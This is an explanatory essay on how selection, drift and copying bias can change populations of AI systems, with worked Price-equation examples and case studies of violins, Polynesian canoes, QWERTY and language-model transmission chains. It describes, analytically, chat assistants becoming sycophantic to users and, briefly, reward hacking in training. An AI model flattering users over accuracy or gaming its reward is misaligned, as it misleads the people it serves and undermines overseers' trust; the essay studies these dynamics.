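# How competition, repeated deployment and institutions change AI systems in ways their designers did not intend

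## How selection can change a designed system

People design every artificial intelligence (AI) system. A company that builds a chatbot decides how it should behave, trains a model on text, tests the result and corrects the faults it finds. A system's intended form is the purpose and behavior its designers set out to build, as shown in their specifications and statements. But other people also affect what AI systems are like years later. Customers switch products, programmers choose one model over another, firms imitate rivals' successful products, and governments buy some systems and forbid others. When people keep or copy some variants more than others because of their traits, those traits become more common. Biologists call this process selection. The selector is whoever or whatever determines which variants stay, such as a group of users, a regulator or a benchmark (a standard test for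 ranking models).

A population of AI systems can change in a direction that no designer chose, even though each system was designed. The worry that it will change for the worse goes back to the nineteenth-century writer Samuel Butler, and the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks restated it for modern systems in 2023. The basic process can occur even if the systems want nothing and their makers are careful. It needs only a few loose conditions, which bacteria, folk songs and language models can all meet.

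### The conditions for selection

In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Members of a population differ from one another (variation). Members with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (differential propagation). Parents that contribute much to later generations tend to have offspring that do so too (heredity). The philosophy of biology chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes a simpler wording of heredity from 1985, that individuals resemble their relations more than they resemble strangers. As long as all three principles hold, the population will change. Fitness measures a variant's success by how much people or nature copy or keep it relative to its rivals. It does not measure quality, so a shoddy assistant that spreads quickly is fitter than an excellent one that nobody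 adopts.

Lewontin's conditions for selection don't require a particular mechanism of inheritance. Traits can pass through genes or culture, as long as offspring resemble their parents. The conditions don't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Similarly, two chatbots in a booming market can both gain users every month while one takes a growing share of the market.

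The argument that selection can change AI systems requires heredity, which looks like the hardest condition for a designed object to meet because a chatbot has no offspring. In *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, a review of forty years of field studies, Svensson (2023) stresses that selection can act on traits with no heritable basis, but that no evolutionary change then follows. If every laboratory built each model from nothing, without regard to what had sold before, buyers' choices among one year's models would have no effect on the next year's.

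In practice, developers reuse much of what shapes an AI system. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights file can copy the model exactly. A system prompt, the standing instruction an operator places before every conversation, takes seconds to copy. Developers can reuse training data, the texts and human ratings a model learns from, for the next model. They can also reuse a training recipe, the methods and settings they use to turn data into a model. Firms also pick up practices from one another, such as how long to test a model before release.

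Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, argues that a descendant model can inherit several things, including weights, training recipe, data, architecture and tokenizer, the component that cuts text into units. A lineage is a chain of systems in which each derives from an earlier one. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up a population of agents built on a large language model (LLM), the type of system that generates text in chatbots, and only the system prompt passed from parent to offspring. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution in Online Communities* applies the evolutionary framework to organizations.

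Company practices fit the scheme less well than model weights do. The behavioral scientist Daniel Nettle (2020) argues in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* that a system counts as inheritance only if influence runs one way, from ancestor to descendant, and an observer can tell which ancestors influenced which descendants, and how strongly. A model fine-tuned (trained further on a small set of data) from public weights has one clear parent. But a firm's testing policy may draw on competitors, regulators and conference talks, and the firm may have influenced all of them in return. In that case fitness has no clear value, and describing the change as selection is only an approximation.

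During training, an algorithm adjusts a single model's weights step by step to reduce its errors. Some writers describe this too in evolutionary language, but Dalla Riva treats it as development, comparable to the growth of one organism. The selection discussed here happens among whole trained models and their lineages, when people copy, modify, deploy or abandon them.

### The Price equation

Around 1970 George Price, a chemist who had worked on the Manhattan Project before he took up evolutionary theory, found a formula that divides any change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else:

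change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is a variant's value for some trait. The growth factor w is the number of copies or users the variant has in the next round for each one it has now, and w̄ is the average of w over the population. Δz is the change in the trait from a variant to its copies or successors. E stands for an average, and all averages weight each variant by its share of the population.

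The selection term is the covariance, Cov(w, z). It is positive when variants with more of the trait grow faster, negative when they grow more slowly, and zero when growth and the trait have no linear association. The transmission term averages the changes that happen in copying, with more weight on fast-growing variants because more of the next generation descends from them. It is zero if copies match their originals.

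Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, goes through the short derivation line by line. A variant with share q in one round has share q × w / w̄ in the next, so the new average is the sum, over all variants, of q × (w / w̄) × (z + Δz). The change in the average is this sum minus the old average, which is the sum of q × z. The terms containing Δz make up the transmission term. The rest is the average of w × z divided by w̄, minus the average of z, which equals the covariance of w and z divided by w̄. Gardner scales fitness so that w̄ equals one, which removes the division. None of these steps involves genes, so Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, can start from the same equation.

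Suppose three chat assistants compete in the same market and differ in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Assistant A gives way to a user's mistaken claim 10% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. Users somewhat prefer agreement, so the more sycophantic assistants grow faster.

| Assistant | Sycophancy rate (z) | Growth factor (w) | Share at start | Share after one round | Share after ten rounds |
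|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.459 | 0.124 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.300 | 0.303 | 0.193 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.200 | 0.239 | 0.683 |
| Average sycophancy rate | | | 0.190 | 0.202 | 0.324 |

The average rate starts at 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.190, and the average growth factor is 1.09. The average of w × z is 0.220. The covariance is 0.220 − 1.09 × 0.190 = 0.0129, and dividing it by 1.09 gives 0.0118. Copying changes nothing, so the transmission term is zero, and the average rate rises from 0.190 to about 0.202 in one round. If the growth factors stay the same, the average rate reaches about 0.32 after ten rounds.

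Users who made a mistaken claim got agreement about one time in five at the start and about one time in three at the end, although no assistant's behavior changed. A developer who audited only its own product would find nothing new. Assistant A did not even lose users, since its growth factor is 1.0, but the other assistants grew faster.

Designers can work against selection, and the transmission term includes the effect of their corrections. If all three developers dislike flattery and make each new version of their assistant 0.01 less sycophantic than the last, the transmission term is −0.01. The average still rises by 0.0018 in the first round, even though every assistant has improved. With a correction of 0.02, the average would fall by about 0.008. This kind of improvement, in which a successor starts from what its predecessor learned, is closer to Lamarck's earlier theory of evolution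 than to Darwin's. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls learned improvements "Lamarckian" when later models or agents inherit them.

Price also showed, as Gardner explains, that the covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the line that best relates fitness to the trait. In the example the slope is one, because each extra 0.1 of sycophancy adds 0.1 to the growth factor. If the three assistants had been equally sycophantic, the variance would have been zero, and selection would not have changed the average, however strongly users preferred agreement. Selection alone also cannot raise the average above 0.4, the rate of assistant C. The average can go higher only if someone makes a new, more sycophantic variant.

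Some critics think the equation is empty. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's promise to win the next match by scoring more goals than the other side. He grants that the equation is an identity, true by definition, and that it predicts nothing, but he values it because it defines selection in a way that holds for any population. Nettle gives a more practical defense, that only splitting the change in an average into two terms shows whether selection caused it. The criticism does apply to the ten-round figure above, because the equation cannot tell us whether users will keep rewarding sycophancy at the same rate, as that figure assumes. In a real market, users might tire of it, or a rival might cut its price.

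### Correlated traits

In the example, users rewarded sycophancy itself, but a selector can also reward one trait and get another along with it. Correlated traits vary together, so selection on one also changes the other. Before the 1980s, field biologists typically measured selection one trait at a time, which made it hard to tell a trait that helped an animal survive from one that merely accompanied it. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, dealt with this by regressing fitness on several traits at once. The regression estimates each trait's direct effect, holding the others constant, and biologists can compare that effect with the total change in the trait.

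One of their examples came from a storm on Lake Michigan, after which Arnold collected 94 bugs from the shore, 39 alive and 55 dead. *Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger, 2017) gives the figures. In the regression, with the other measurements equal, an increase of one standard deviation in the thorax raised relative fitness by 0.58. Yet the average thorax of the survivors was 0.06 of a standard deviation smaller than that of the whole sample, which alone would suggest that a large thorax was of no use, or a small handicap. The benefit was hidden mainly because bugs with large thoraxes tended to have large wings, with a correlation of 0.71, and an increase of one standard deviation in the wings lowered relative fitness by 0.74. The indirect effect through the wings was thus −0.74 × 0.71, or about −0.53, which cancelled nearly all of the benefit. Smaller effects through the other two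 body parts took the total just below zero.

The accompanying trait may also do nothing for survival. When a drought killed most of the finches on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major in 1977, the survivors were larger in every measured trait. According to CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits*, selection mainly favored heavier birds and deeper beaks, which could crack the big seeds that remained. Researchers found no evidence that selection acted on beak length, which may have increased only because long beaks went with deep beaks and heavy bodies.

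Something similar happened in the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues. In one version, agents that solved arithmetic problems paid for every token, or unit of text, that they produced. The population evolved toward short answers and its accuracy collapsed, although the market neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy. Models tend to calculate better when they write out their steps, so the pressure to be brief also made them less accurate. The experimenters chose the task because they already knew of this link. In a commercial market, nobody may know of such a link until it has caused visible harm.

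The regression method can only assign effects to traits that somebody has measured, and Svensson describes an ongoing dispute about how far such analyses identify causes at all. This weakness would be worse for AI than for bugs because a chatbot has so many traits. An analyst who found that sycophantic assistants grow faster might be crediting sycophancy with an effect of speed, a warm tone or the firm's advertising budget.

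### Four rival explanations

When an AI system does something its designers did not want, the simplest explanation other than selection is a training error. A developer may mislabel data, or set up a reward that the model can earn without doing the task, a failure that researchers call reward hacking. Such errors can produce an unwanted trait in a single model, even if it has no rivals or successors. Timing distinguishes this from selection, because the trait is present when training ends, before anyone has chosen among finished variants. Selection can still preserve the trait later, if users prefer the faulty model and the developer builds the next one from it.

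Copying bias, a tendency of the copying process itself to change things in one direction without any selection, is harder to rule out. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, describe a student who corrects a lecturer's spelling mistake without thinking while taking notes. If many people "repair" what they copy in the same way, the whole population of copies will change, even if no version is copied by more people than any other.

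Nettle shows by simulation that a trend can look like the result of selection when it isn't. He modeled 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each newcomer learning from five singers of the previous generation, and tracked how complex and unpredictable the songs were. In one run, simple songs attracted more learners, so selection made songs simpler. In another, learners chose their teachers at random but forgot small details and filled the gaps with something more obvious, so songs became simpler through copying bias alone. In a third, elaborate singers had prestige and attracted more pupils, so selection favored complexity, but songs still became simpler because forgetting had a stronger effect than prestige. The curves from the three runs look almost identical. A steady trend, even toward something that suits its users well, is therefore weak evidence for selection unless somebody has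 recorded who copied whom.

An experimenter can get around this difficulty by switching selection off. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral version of their market in which they removed agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of other randomly chosen agents. Any consistent trend in the neutral version would have to come from the copying, and they could compare the markets with selection against that version. Such a control seldom exists outside the laboratory.

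Culture can also change through drift, which is chance variation in what people copy. Billiard and Alvergne (2017) argue in *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* that researchers who study culture have neglected it. They point out that in genetics and ecology, a researcher who claims selection now has to show that it explains the data better than a neutral model, in which no variant has any advantage. The test is not always conclusive. One group of archaeologists found that the decorations on a set of roughly 7,000-year-old pots from western Germany were compatible with chance, but others applied different statistics to the same sample and concluded that they were not. Drift is strongest in small populations, where a variant can easily vanish by accident. We should therefore be cautious about trends among the few leading AI developers, since a delayed launch or one executive's taste can shift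 an average over five firms.

The remaining possibility is that the developer wanted the trait, or knew of it and accepted it for the sake of revenue. Specifications, internal messages and the dates of decisions can help establish this, but outsiders often lack them. Selection can still operate when a choice is deliberate. As Claidière and colleagues note, people often produce cultural variants on purpose to achieve particular goals, and those variants then compete like any others. A developer can intend every feature of its own product without intending the mix of products that the market ends up with. A team may also deliberately ship whichever update earns the best user ratings without knowing which trait of the update earned them.

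### Five questions for each case

An investigator deciding among these explanations needs much the same facts about a musical instrument as about a chatbot, and can find them by asking five questions.

1. What varied? Selection needs differences to act on, and they have to exist before the selector makes its choice.
2. What passed from one version to the next? The answer may be a set of weights, a drawing or a habit, and it shows how faithful the copying was and where a copying bias could have entered.
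3. What did the selecting, and which trait did it reward? Without a known selector, drift remains a serious candidate.
4. What changed that nobody had asked for? This calls for some record of the intended form, so that an investigator can distinguish an unwanted trait from one that the makers planned.
5. Did the makers notice, and could they reverse the change? A firm that controls the only copy of a model can withdraw it. A firm whose model thousands of strangers have already copied cannot, and one whose customers prefer the altered version may find that reversal costs it the market.

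## Earlier technologies: violins, canoes and keyboards

Violins, canoes and typewriters have much longer records than chatbots, and researchers have used those records to ask whether selection changed these objects. People made them deliberately, often with great skill, but the violin makers of Cremona, in northern Italy, improved their instrument in a way that nobody at the time could have explained. Typists around the world came to use a keyboard layout that dealt with a mechanical problem of the 1870s. In Polynesia, the working parts of canoes differed less from island to island than the decorations did, and researchers still disagree about why.

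### Violins

Air moves in and out of a violin's body through two f-shaped holes in the top plate. This movement is especially strong at one low frequency, the air resonance, and gives power to the instrument's low notes. In *The evolution of air resonance power efficiency in the violin*, Nia, Jain and colleagues (2015) calculated how the shape of the holes affects that power. Most of the air passes close to the edge of a hole. For holes of a given shape, the conductance, which measures how easily air flows through, is therefore proportional to the length of the edge rather than the area of the hole. A long, thin slot lets more air through than a round hole of the same area.

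Tenth-century European fiddles had round holes. Makers later cut semicircles, then c-shapes, and by the sixteenth century the f-shape of the violin. If the area of the hole stays the same, these changes triple its edge length and raise its conductance to air flow by about half. In a model of a wooden body that flexes, acoustic power grows as conductance to the exponent 1.7, so the change of shape roughly doubled the acoustic power.

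The researchers also measured the f-holes of 470 violins made between about 1550 and 1750 in the Cremona workshops of the Amati, Stradivari and Guarneri families. The holes grew about 30% longer over that period, enough by itself to raise the sound power by nearly 60%. Longer holes also raise the frequency of the air resonance, but the makers gradually enlarged the body, which lowers that frequency, and it stayed within a semitone of the usual pitch standards.

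To find out whether such changes needed a plan, Nia and colleagues compared their speed with what imperfect copying could supply. A craftsman who cuts by hand never reproduces a hole exactly. Suppose a workshop has N recent violins and always copies the one with the longest holes. The fastest change that accidents alone can feed is then:

limit = (expected longest of N holes − average hole) / time between generations

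If copying errors follow a bell curve, the longer of two holes is expected to exceed the mean length by about 0.56 standard deviations. Every rate of change the team measured for the period before the nineteenth century was at least ten times slower than the limit for a choice between two holes (N = 2), so a weak preference for longer holes would have been enough to produce the changes.

This result depends on the researchers' assumption that a generation lasts a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. If makers usually copied violins that were a year old, the limit would be ten times lower, and the fastest changes might come close to it. A rate far above the limit would suggest planning, but a rate below it fits accidents and small deliberate changes equally well, as Nia and colleagues acknowledge. A copying bias like the forgetting in Nettle's simulated songs could also produce the trend,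 for example if a knife following a template tended to cut slightly outside the line. In MIT's *Power Efficiency in the Violin*, the senior researcher, Nicholas Makris, claims only that the changes are "still within the possibility of natural mutation".

Even a maker who lengthened the holes on purpose could not have known the physics. The physicist Lord Rayleigh later observed that conductance grows with the linear size of a hole, but he had a solution only for circles and ellipses. The 2015 study provided the general proof. Makers could still hear which violins were louder and copy those, and musicians had reason to want them because ensembles and concert rooms were growing. The lute almost disappeared over the same centuries, perhaps partly because it was quieter.

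Two scientists who redesigned the violin from theory did worse than the workshops. Savart built a trapezoidal violin in 1817 and Chanot a guitar-shaped one in 1819, both with new sound holes. The team calculated that the edges of those holes were 34% and 30% shorter than those of the classical f-holes, and that the air-resonance power was 23% and 17% lower. Neither design caught on. The workshops had reached a better hole by copying what sounded good than Savart and Chanot reached by reasoning, though two failures are a small sample and power at one resonance is only part of what makes a good violin. Mistakes also did little harm in the workshops, since a maker who disliked a longer hole could cut a shorter one in the next violin.

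### Polynesian canoes

In 1908 the French philosopher Alain gave a Darwinian account of boats. He wrote that every boat is copied from another boat, and that a badly made one sinks after a voyage or two and is never copied, so the sea determines which designs last. *Natural selection and cultural rates of change* (Rogers and Ehrlich, 2008) looked for signs of this process in the canoes of ten Polynesian island groups and Fiji. Settlers spread through the region from a common origin over the last 2,500 to 3,000 years, often on dangerous voyages, with death rates as high as 50% in simulations.

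Rogers and Ehrlich used a three-volume survey from the 1930s to list 134 features of canoes and record which island groups had each one. They classed 96 as functional, such as the way builders lashed the outrigger (a float that steadies the hull), and 38 as symbolic, such as carved figureheads and painted paddles. For each pair of island groups, they calculated a distance by dividing the number of features that only one group had by the number that at least one had. If two groups shared ten features and another five occurred in only one of them, the distance would be 5/15, or 0.33. Since the islanders had a common origin, the researchers took a larger distance to mean faster change.

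The distances between island groups were smaller for functional features than for symbolic ones. An ordinary statistical test put the probability of such a difference arising by chance at about one in 80 million, but that test treats the 55 pairs of island groups as independent, and each group appears in ten of them. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels "functional" and "symbolic" among the features 10,000 times and repeated the comparison each time. Only 56 shuffles produced a difference as large as the real one. The researchers concluded that functional features had changed more slowly because selection removed bad variants, probably through drownings, poor catches and failed migrations.

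The difference is fairly well established, but its cause is uncertain. Builders may have kept designs they could see worked, and Rogers and Ehrlich grant that such choices could explain the result as well as deaths at sea. In a commentary, the archaeologist Shennan (2008) suggested that people may also copy whatever most of their neighbors do, in which case a feature can spread for reasons unrelated to its qualities. Macdonald, Blanco-Portillo and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples*, likewise consider selection on canoe structure hard to separate from such biases. They add that neither structure nor decoration follows a family tree of the islands, so builders probably borrowed from several sources, which makes it harder to tell who copied whom.

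The comparison also lacks a neutral baseline. Rogers and Ehrlich suggest that islanders deliberately changed their decorations to distinguish themselves from other groups. If so, the gap between the two rates might come from unusually fast change in the decorations, and would be weak evidence about selection on hulls and outriggers.

Beheim and Bell (2011), in *Inheritance, ecology and the evolution of the canoes of east Oceania*, used a different method on the same records. They merged or dropped many features, leaving 65, and compared 27 statistical models that predicted where each feature would occur. Models that used both the order in which people settled the islands and the islands' environment received 99% of the statistical weight. None of the models explained decoration well, but only four of the 65 features were decorative, too few to support a firm conclusion.

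Their results also help explain why working parts sometimes disappeared. New Zealand's trees were large enough for builders to make a stable canoe from a single trunk. After long-distance voyages ended, they gave up outriggers and double hulls altogether, although such features had kept people alive elsewhere. Beheim and Bell warn that their list may undercount designs found only in New Zealand or Hawaii, and that all analyses of these canoes may depend on how researchers code the features.

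Selection would have favored canoes that brought their crews home, whether it happened through losses at sea or through the builders' choices. The dispute is therefore about how much the builders understood, and there is little sign that selection worked against what they wanted.

### The QWERTY keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the standard QWERTY keyboard to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. In his machine, metal bars carrying the letters swung up against the paper from below, and they jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics made the last changes. These included moving the R to the top row, which then held all the letters a salesman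 needed to type the brand name, TYPE WRITER.

*Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) concludes that Sholes's layout was about as close to an optimal solution to a serious but temporary problem as its designers' resources allowed. But by the 1880s other inventors were building typewriters that had no typebars to jam. Some used the Ideal layout, whose home row had ten letters that are enough to write over 70% of English words. Remington's lead was small, with perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States in 1880. Even so, between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

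David explains this by the arrival of touch typing in the late 1880s. Offices now wanted typewriters with a layout that trained typists knew, and typists wanted to learn a layout that many offices had. Each new user of QWERTY therefore made it more attractive to the next. Manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, but a typist who had memorized one layout would need weeks to learn another, so the manufacturers changed their machines to suit the typists.

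### How early adoptions can decide the winner

David drew on a model by the economist Brian Arthur, who described it in a 1983 working paper and published it in 1989. The model applies to any product with increasing returns, meaning that each adoption makes it more valuable to later adopters. In the model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies. Each person prefers one of them but also gains from choosing what others have chosen.

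Suppose typists choose between layouts X and Y. Half of them value X at 10 and Y at 8, while the other half value X at 8 and Y at 12. On average, X is worth 9 and Y is worth 10. Each typist who adopts a layout adds 1 to its value for those who choose later. In the run below, typists who initially prefer X happen to choose early.

| Typist | Leans toward | Value of X | Value of Y | Chooses | Lead of X afterwards |
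|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 10 | 8 | X | 1 |
| 2 | X | 11 | 8 | X | 2 |
| 3 | Y | 10 | 12 | Y | 1 |
| 4 | X | 12 | 9 | X | 2 |
| 5 | X | 13 | 9 | X | 3 |
| 6 | Y | 12 | 13 | Y | 2 |
| 7 | X | 14 | 10 | X | 3 |
| 8 | X | 15 | 10 | X | 4 |
| 9 | X | 16 | 10 | X | 5 |
| 10 | Y | 15 | 14 | X | 6 |
| 11 | Y | 16 | 14 | X | 7 |
| 12 | Y | 17 | 14 | X | 8 |

Up to the ninth typist, everyone follows their own preference. Once X leads by five, even typists who prefer Y do better with X, so nobody chooses Y after that. If the same twelve people arrive in the opposite order, the first three choose Y, the fourth finds Y worth 11 and X only 10, and all twelve choose Y.

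Typists who lean toward X give it up once Y leads by three, and those who lean toward Y give it up once X leads by five. Until one of these points is reached, each adoption is equally likely to move the lead by one in either direction. X, the layout that is worth less on average, therefore has a probability of 3/(3 + 5), or 37.5%, of taking the market. It takes fifteen adoptions on average for one layout or the other to win. Without increasing returns, everyone would follow their own taste and the two layouts would share the market equally.

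The early part of such a run is drift, because only the order of arrival decides which technology leads. After that, the selector rewards the number of existing users. Economists call such a process path dependent because its outcome depends on early events that later improvement does not undo. If X led by 50, an inventor would have to raise the value of Y by more than 46 to win over even a typist who leaned toward Y.

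The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If the benefit of other users stopped growing after the third adopter, X would never be worth more than 11 to typists who leaned toward Y, and those typists would still choose Y. Adopters in the model also never look ahead or switch, and nobody owns a layout or gives away machines to build an early lead. David notes that a layout can also win merely because buyers expect it to.

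### Whether QWERTY is worse

David went further and called QWERTY "the wrong system". He pointed to a rival layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in the 1930s. US Navy experiments in the 1940s had reportedly shown that retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard would pay for itself within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They restated their case for general readers in *Typing Errors* (1996), published in the magazine *Reason*.

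Liebowitz and Margolis eventually found the Navy report at an organization that promoted the Dvorak keyboard. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak had gone from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, while eighteen who got more practice on QWERTY had gained 28%. But the report compared the first test with the last for the Dvorak group, and the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four for the QWERTY group, which hid some of the QWERTY group's improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain almost in half. By one account, Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, had run the experiment himself.

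In the 1950s, a better-controlled study for the US government found evidence against switching to Dvorak. Ten typists who retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day needed well over 25 days to regain their old speed. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Later estimates are more favorable to Dvorak but don't suggest that keeping QWERTY was a great loss. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, had eight experienced QWERTY typists type common pairs of letters on both keyboards and found a 4% advantage for Dvorak.

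A 4% advantage would seldom justify retraining an experienced typist. If retraining takes 100 hours, the typist has to do about 2,600 hours' worth of typing to get that time back, which would take seven years at an hour a day. So the government study could be right to advise against retraining even if Dvorak were the better layout for beginners, who have no old skill to lose. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* describes the general case, in which the losses from switching exceed the gains, so each user does best to stay with the existing technology even though everyone might have been better off starting with the other one.

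Liebowitz and Margolis also doubt that chance decided which keyboard layout won. The usual story gives much weight to an 1888 typing match in Cincinnati, which a touch typist on a Remington won. The Reason article shows that such contests were common and that typists using a rival machine, the Caligraph, set records within months. Most typists at the time were learning from scratch, so a clearly better layout could have won them over. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that the economists Hossain and Morgan found no case of people staying with an inferior product in laboratory markets. A laboratory can hardly reproduce years of trained habit, however.

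These objections weaken the claim that the market chose badly more than the claim of path dependence. Few users have switched even now that a computer can change its layout in seconds. This could equally well be because other layouts are only slightly better or because retraining takes a lot of effort. The evidence supports a modest version of David's case. QWERTY stayed dominant after its original purpose had gone, largely because people already knew it, and the loss from this was probably small.

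People copied the louder violins, so the instrument improved even though nobody understood why. Selection did not favor better keyboards in the same way, because offices bought QWERTY machines to suit what typists already knew. That familiarity would have protected the layout whether it was good or bad.

### The hardware lottery in AI

AI research also depends on what is already in place. In a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the neural network, the kind of model behind today's chatbots. Researchers had the basic training method by the 1980s, but it needs a vast number of simple multiplications, which the processors of the time mostly did one after another. Graphics chips, developed for video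 games, can do many at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats, and a year later, Hooker notes, another team did the same task with two ordinary processor cores and four graphics chips.

The conditions that David described for typewriters also apply to AI models. A model design is worth more if fast chips and software exist for it, and chipmakers have more reason to support designs that many customers use. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which most language models now use, processes all the words of a training text in parallel. Its main predecessor processed them in order, which left much of a graphics chip idle. As developers spent more on transformers, chipmakers and programmers tuned their products to them, so an unfamiliar design had to compete against years of such work.

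The keyboard dispute suggests some caution about the word "lottery". To show that a better idea lost, someone has to compare it with the winner on hardware that suits it, and such hardware may not exist. Speed on available chips is also a real advantage to a developer with a fixed budget. And companies can design hardware to suit an idea when enough money is at stake, as Google did with the neural network chips it began using in 2015. But a new chip takes years and a lot of money to develop, so a small research group with an unusual design usually has to use chips built for other designs.

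## What changes when designs and texts are copied

The violin makers of Cremona left no record of what they understood, so nobody can say how much their understanding contributed to the better sound holes. In 2019 Maxime Derex, who studies cultural evolution, and colleagues in Lille, France, studied the same question in a laboratory. They built a wheel with four spokes and a weight that slides along each spoke, and asked students to place the weights so that the wheel would roll down a one-meter track as fast as possible. The speed depends on two properties. The wheel spins up more easily when its weights are close to the hub, and it gets a better start when its center of mass starts higher.

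The students worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts, and everyone after the first saw the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds. Across 14 chains, the average speed on a student's final attempt rose from 123.6 meters per hour for the first person to 145.7 for the fifth, out of a possible 154 or so. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. They could also answer "no difference", so guessing would have given about 3.3 correct answers. Scores on this test did not improve along the chains, averaging 4.60 for the first students and 4.47 for the last.

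In another 14 chains, students also wrote a short theory of the wheel for the next person, but speeds rose no faster. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only six got one that covered both the distance of the weights from the hub and the center of mass. Reading only about the distance narrowed the range of wheels students tried, mostly to compact, balanced ones. These students then did better on test questions about distance and worse on questions about the center of mass.

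The experimenters passed on each student's last two wheels whether they were good or bad, so any selection took place within a student's five attempts, as the student timed the wheels and kept what worked. But the attempts were far from random. Even without a theory, students tended to put the center of mass in the middle or toward the side where it helps, so they had some useful intuitions.

François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon partly repeated the experiment and gave those intuitions more credit. They argued that people improve technology through technical reasoning, a largely wordless ability to work out how physical objects behave. In their version, people who worked with the wheel came to understand it better even when they received nothing from a predecessor. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024)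 compared both studies with their own, in which 90 people in Gothenburg formed 18 chains. Grades for the written theories, on a scale from 0 to 4, rose by about 0.4 per person over the first four people in a chain. Better theories correlated with faster wheels, but scores on the picture test correlated with neither theory grades nor wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original test was flawed because it asked people to compare wheels when they had practiced building them.

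This is a fair objection to the claim that understanding did not improve, but the theory grades have weaknesses too. People read their predecessor's theory before writing their own, so a theory could improve simply because each person copied it and added something. Grades and speeds also both rose along the chain, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. The Lille result supports a narrower claim, that a chain of people can come close to the best design while few of them can explain it. In all three versions, people could use a clock to see which wheels were better.

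### Cultural attraction

Copies change even when no one chooses between rival versions. The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that people rarely reproduce exactly what they hear or see, and that their changes tend to go in particular directions. If so, repeated copying will move many different starting versions toward similar forms, which Sperber called attractors. Hawaiian speakers, for example, fit English words to the sounds of their own language. They turn r into l, and both s and t into k, which is how "Merry Christmas" became "Mele Kalikimaka".

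In *Culture without copying or selection* (2021), Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues simulated inaccurate copying with 100 items scattered over a square. In each round, every new item started from a randomly chosen old one and moved some distance, usually toward the center. The items soon gathered at the center and stayed there, although no item had an advantage. A second simulation added selection. Changes went in random directions, but each new item started from whichever of two old ones was closer to the center, and the items again gathered there.

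Attraction and selection lead to much the same end state, but Acerbi and colleagues found two differences in how they reach it. Under attraction, copies at first differed greatly from their originals, then differed less as the items approached the center, while under selection they differed little throughout. Selection also worked faster in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an item near the center, but population size did not affect attraction. These differences depend partly on how the researchers set up the two processes. A weak copying bias that moved items in small steps would look more like selection.

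Sperber's supporters use "attraction" broadly, and Claidière and colleagues treat selection as a special case of it. The narrower term "copying bias" is more useful to a designer because it excludes selection.

### Language models in a chain

To study how copying changes a text, psychologists use a version of the children's game of telephone, in which each person retells a story to the next. Researchers can do the same with a language model by feeding its output back to it as the next input. Each text then has exactly one successor, so the selection term of the Price equation is zero and any change in the average text comes from the copying.

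Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave an early version of ChatGPT material from five experiments with people and asked it for a shorter summary three times in a row, with five such chains per experiment. Like the people in the original studies, the model kept more of some kinds of content than others. The gap was about 6 percentage points for details that fit gender stereotypes over those that did not, 12 for negative over positive events, 32 for social over other information, and 52 for warnings of danger over other statements about a product. The model also tended to resolve ambiguous details negatively, such as whether a man who "takes" an old woman's bag is helping her or robbing her.

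People may favor threats and gossip because attention to them helped their ancestors survive. A model has no such history. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that it favors such content when it summarizes stories because it learned from human writing, where people had already kept and repeated that content. However, the experiments used few stories and a single model, and most of the change happened in the first summary.

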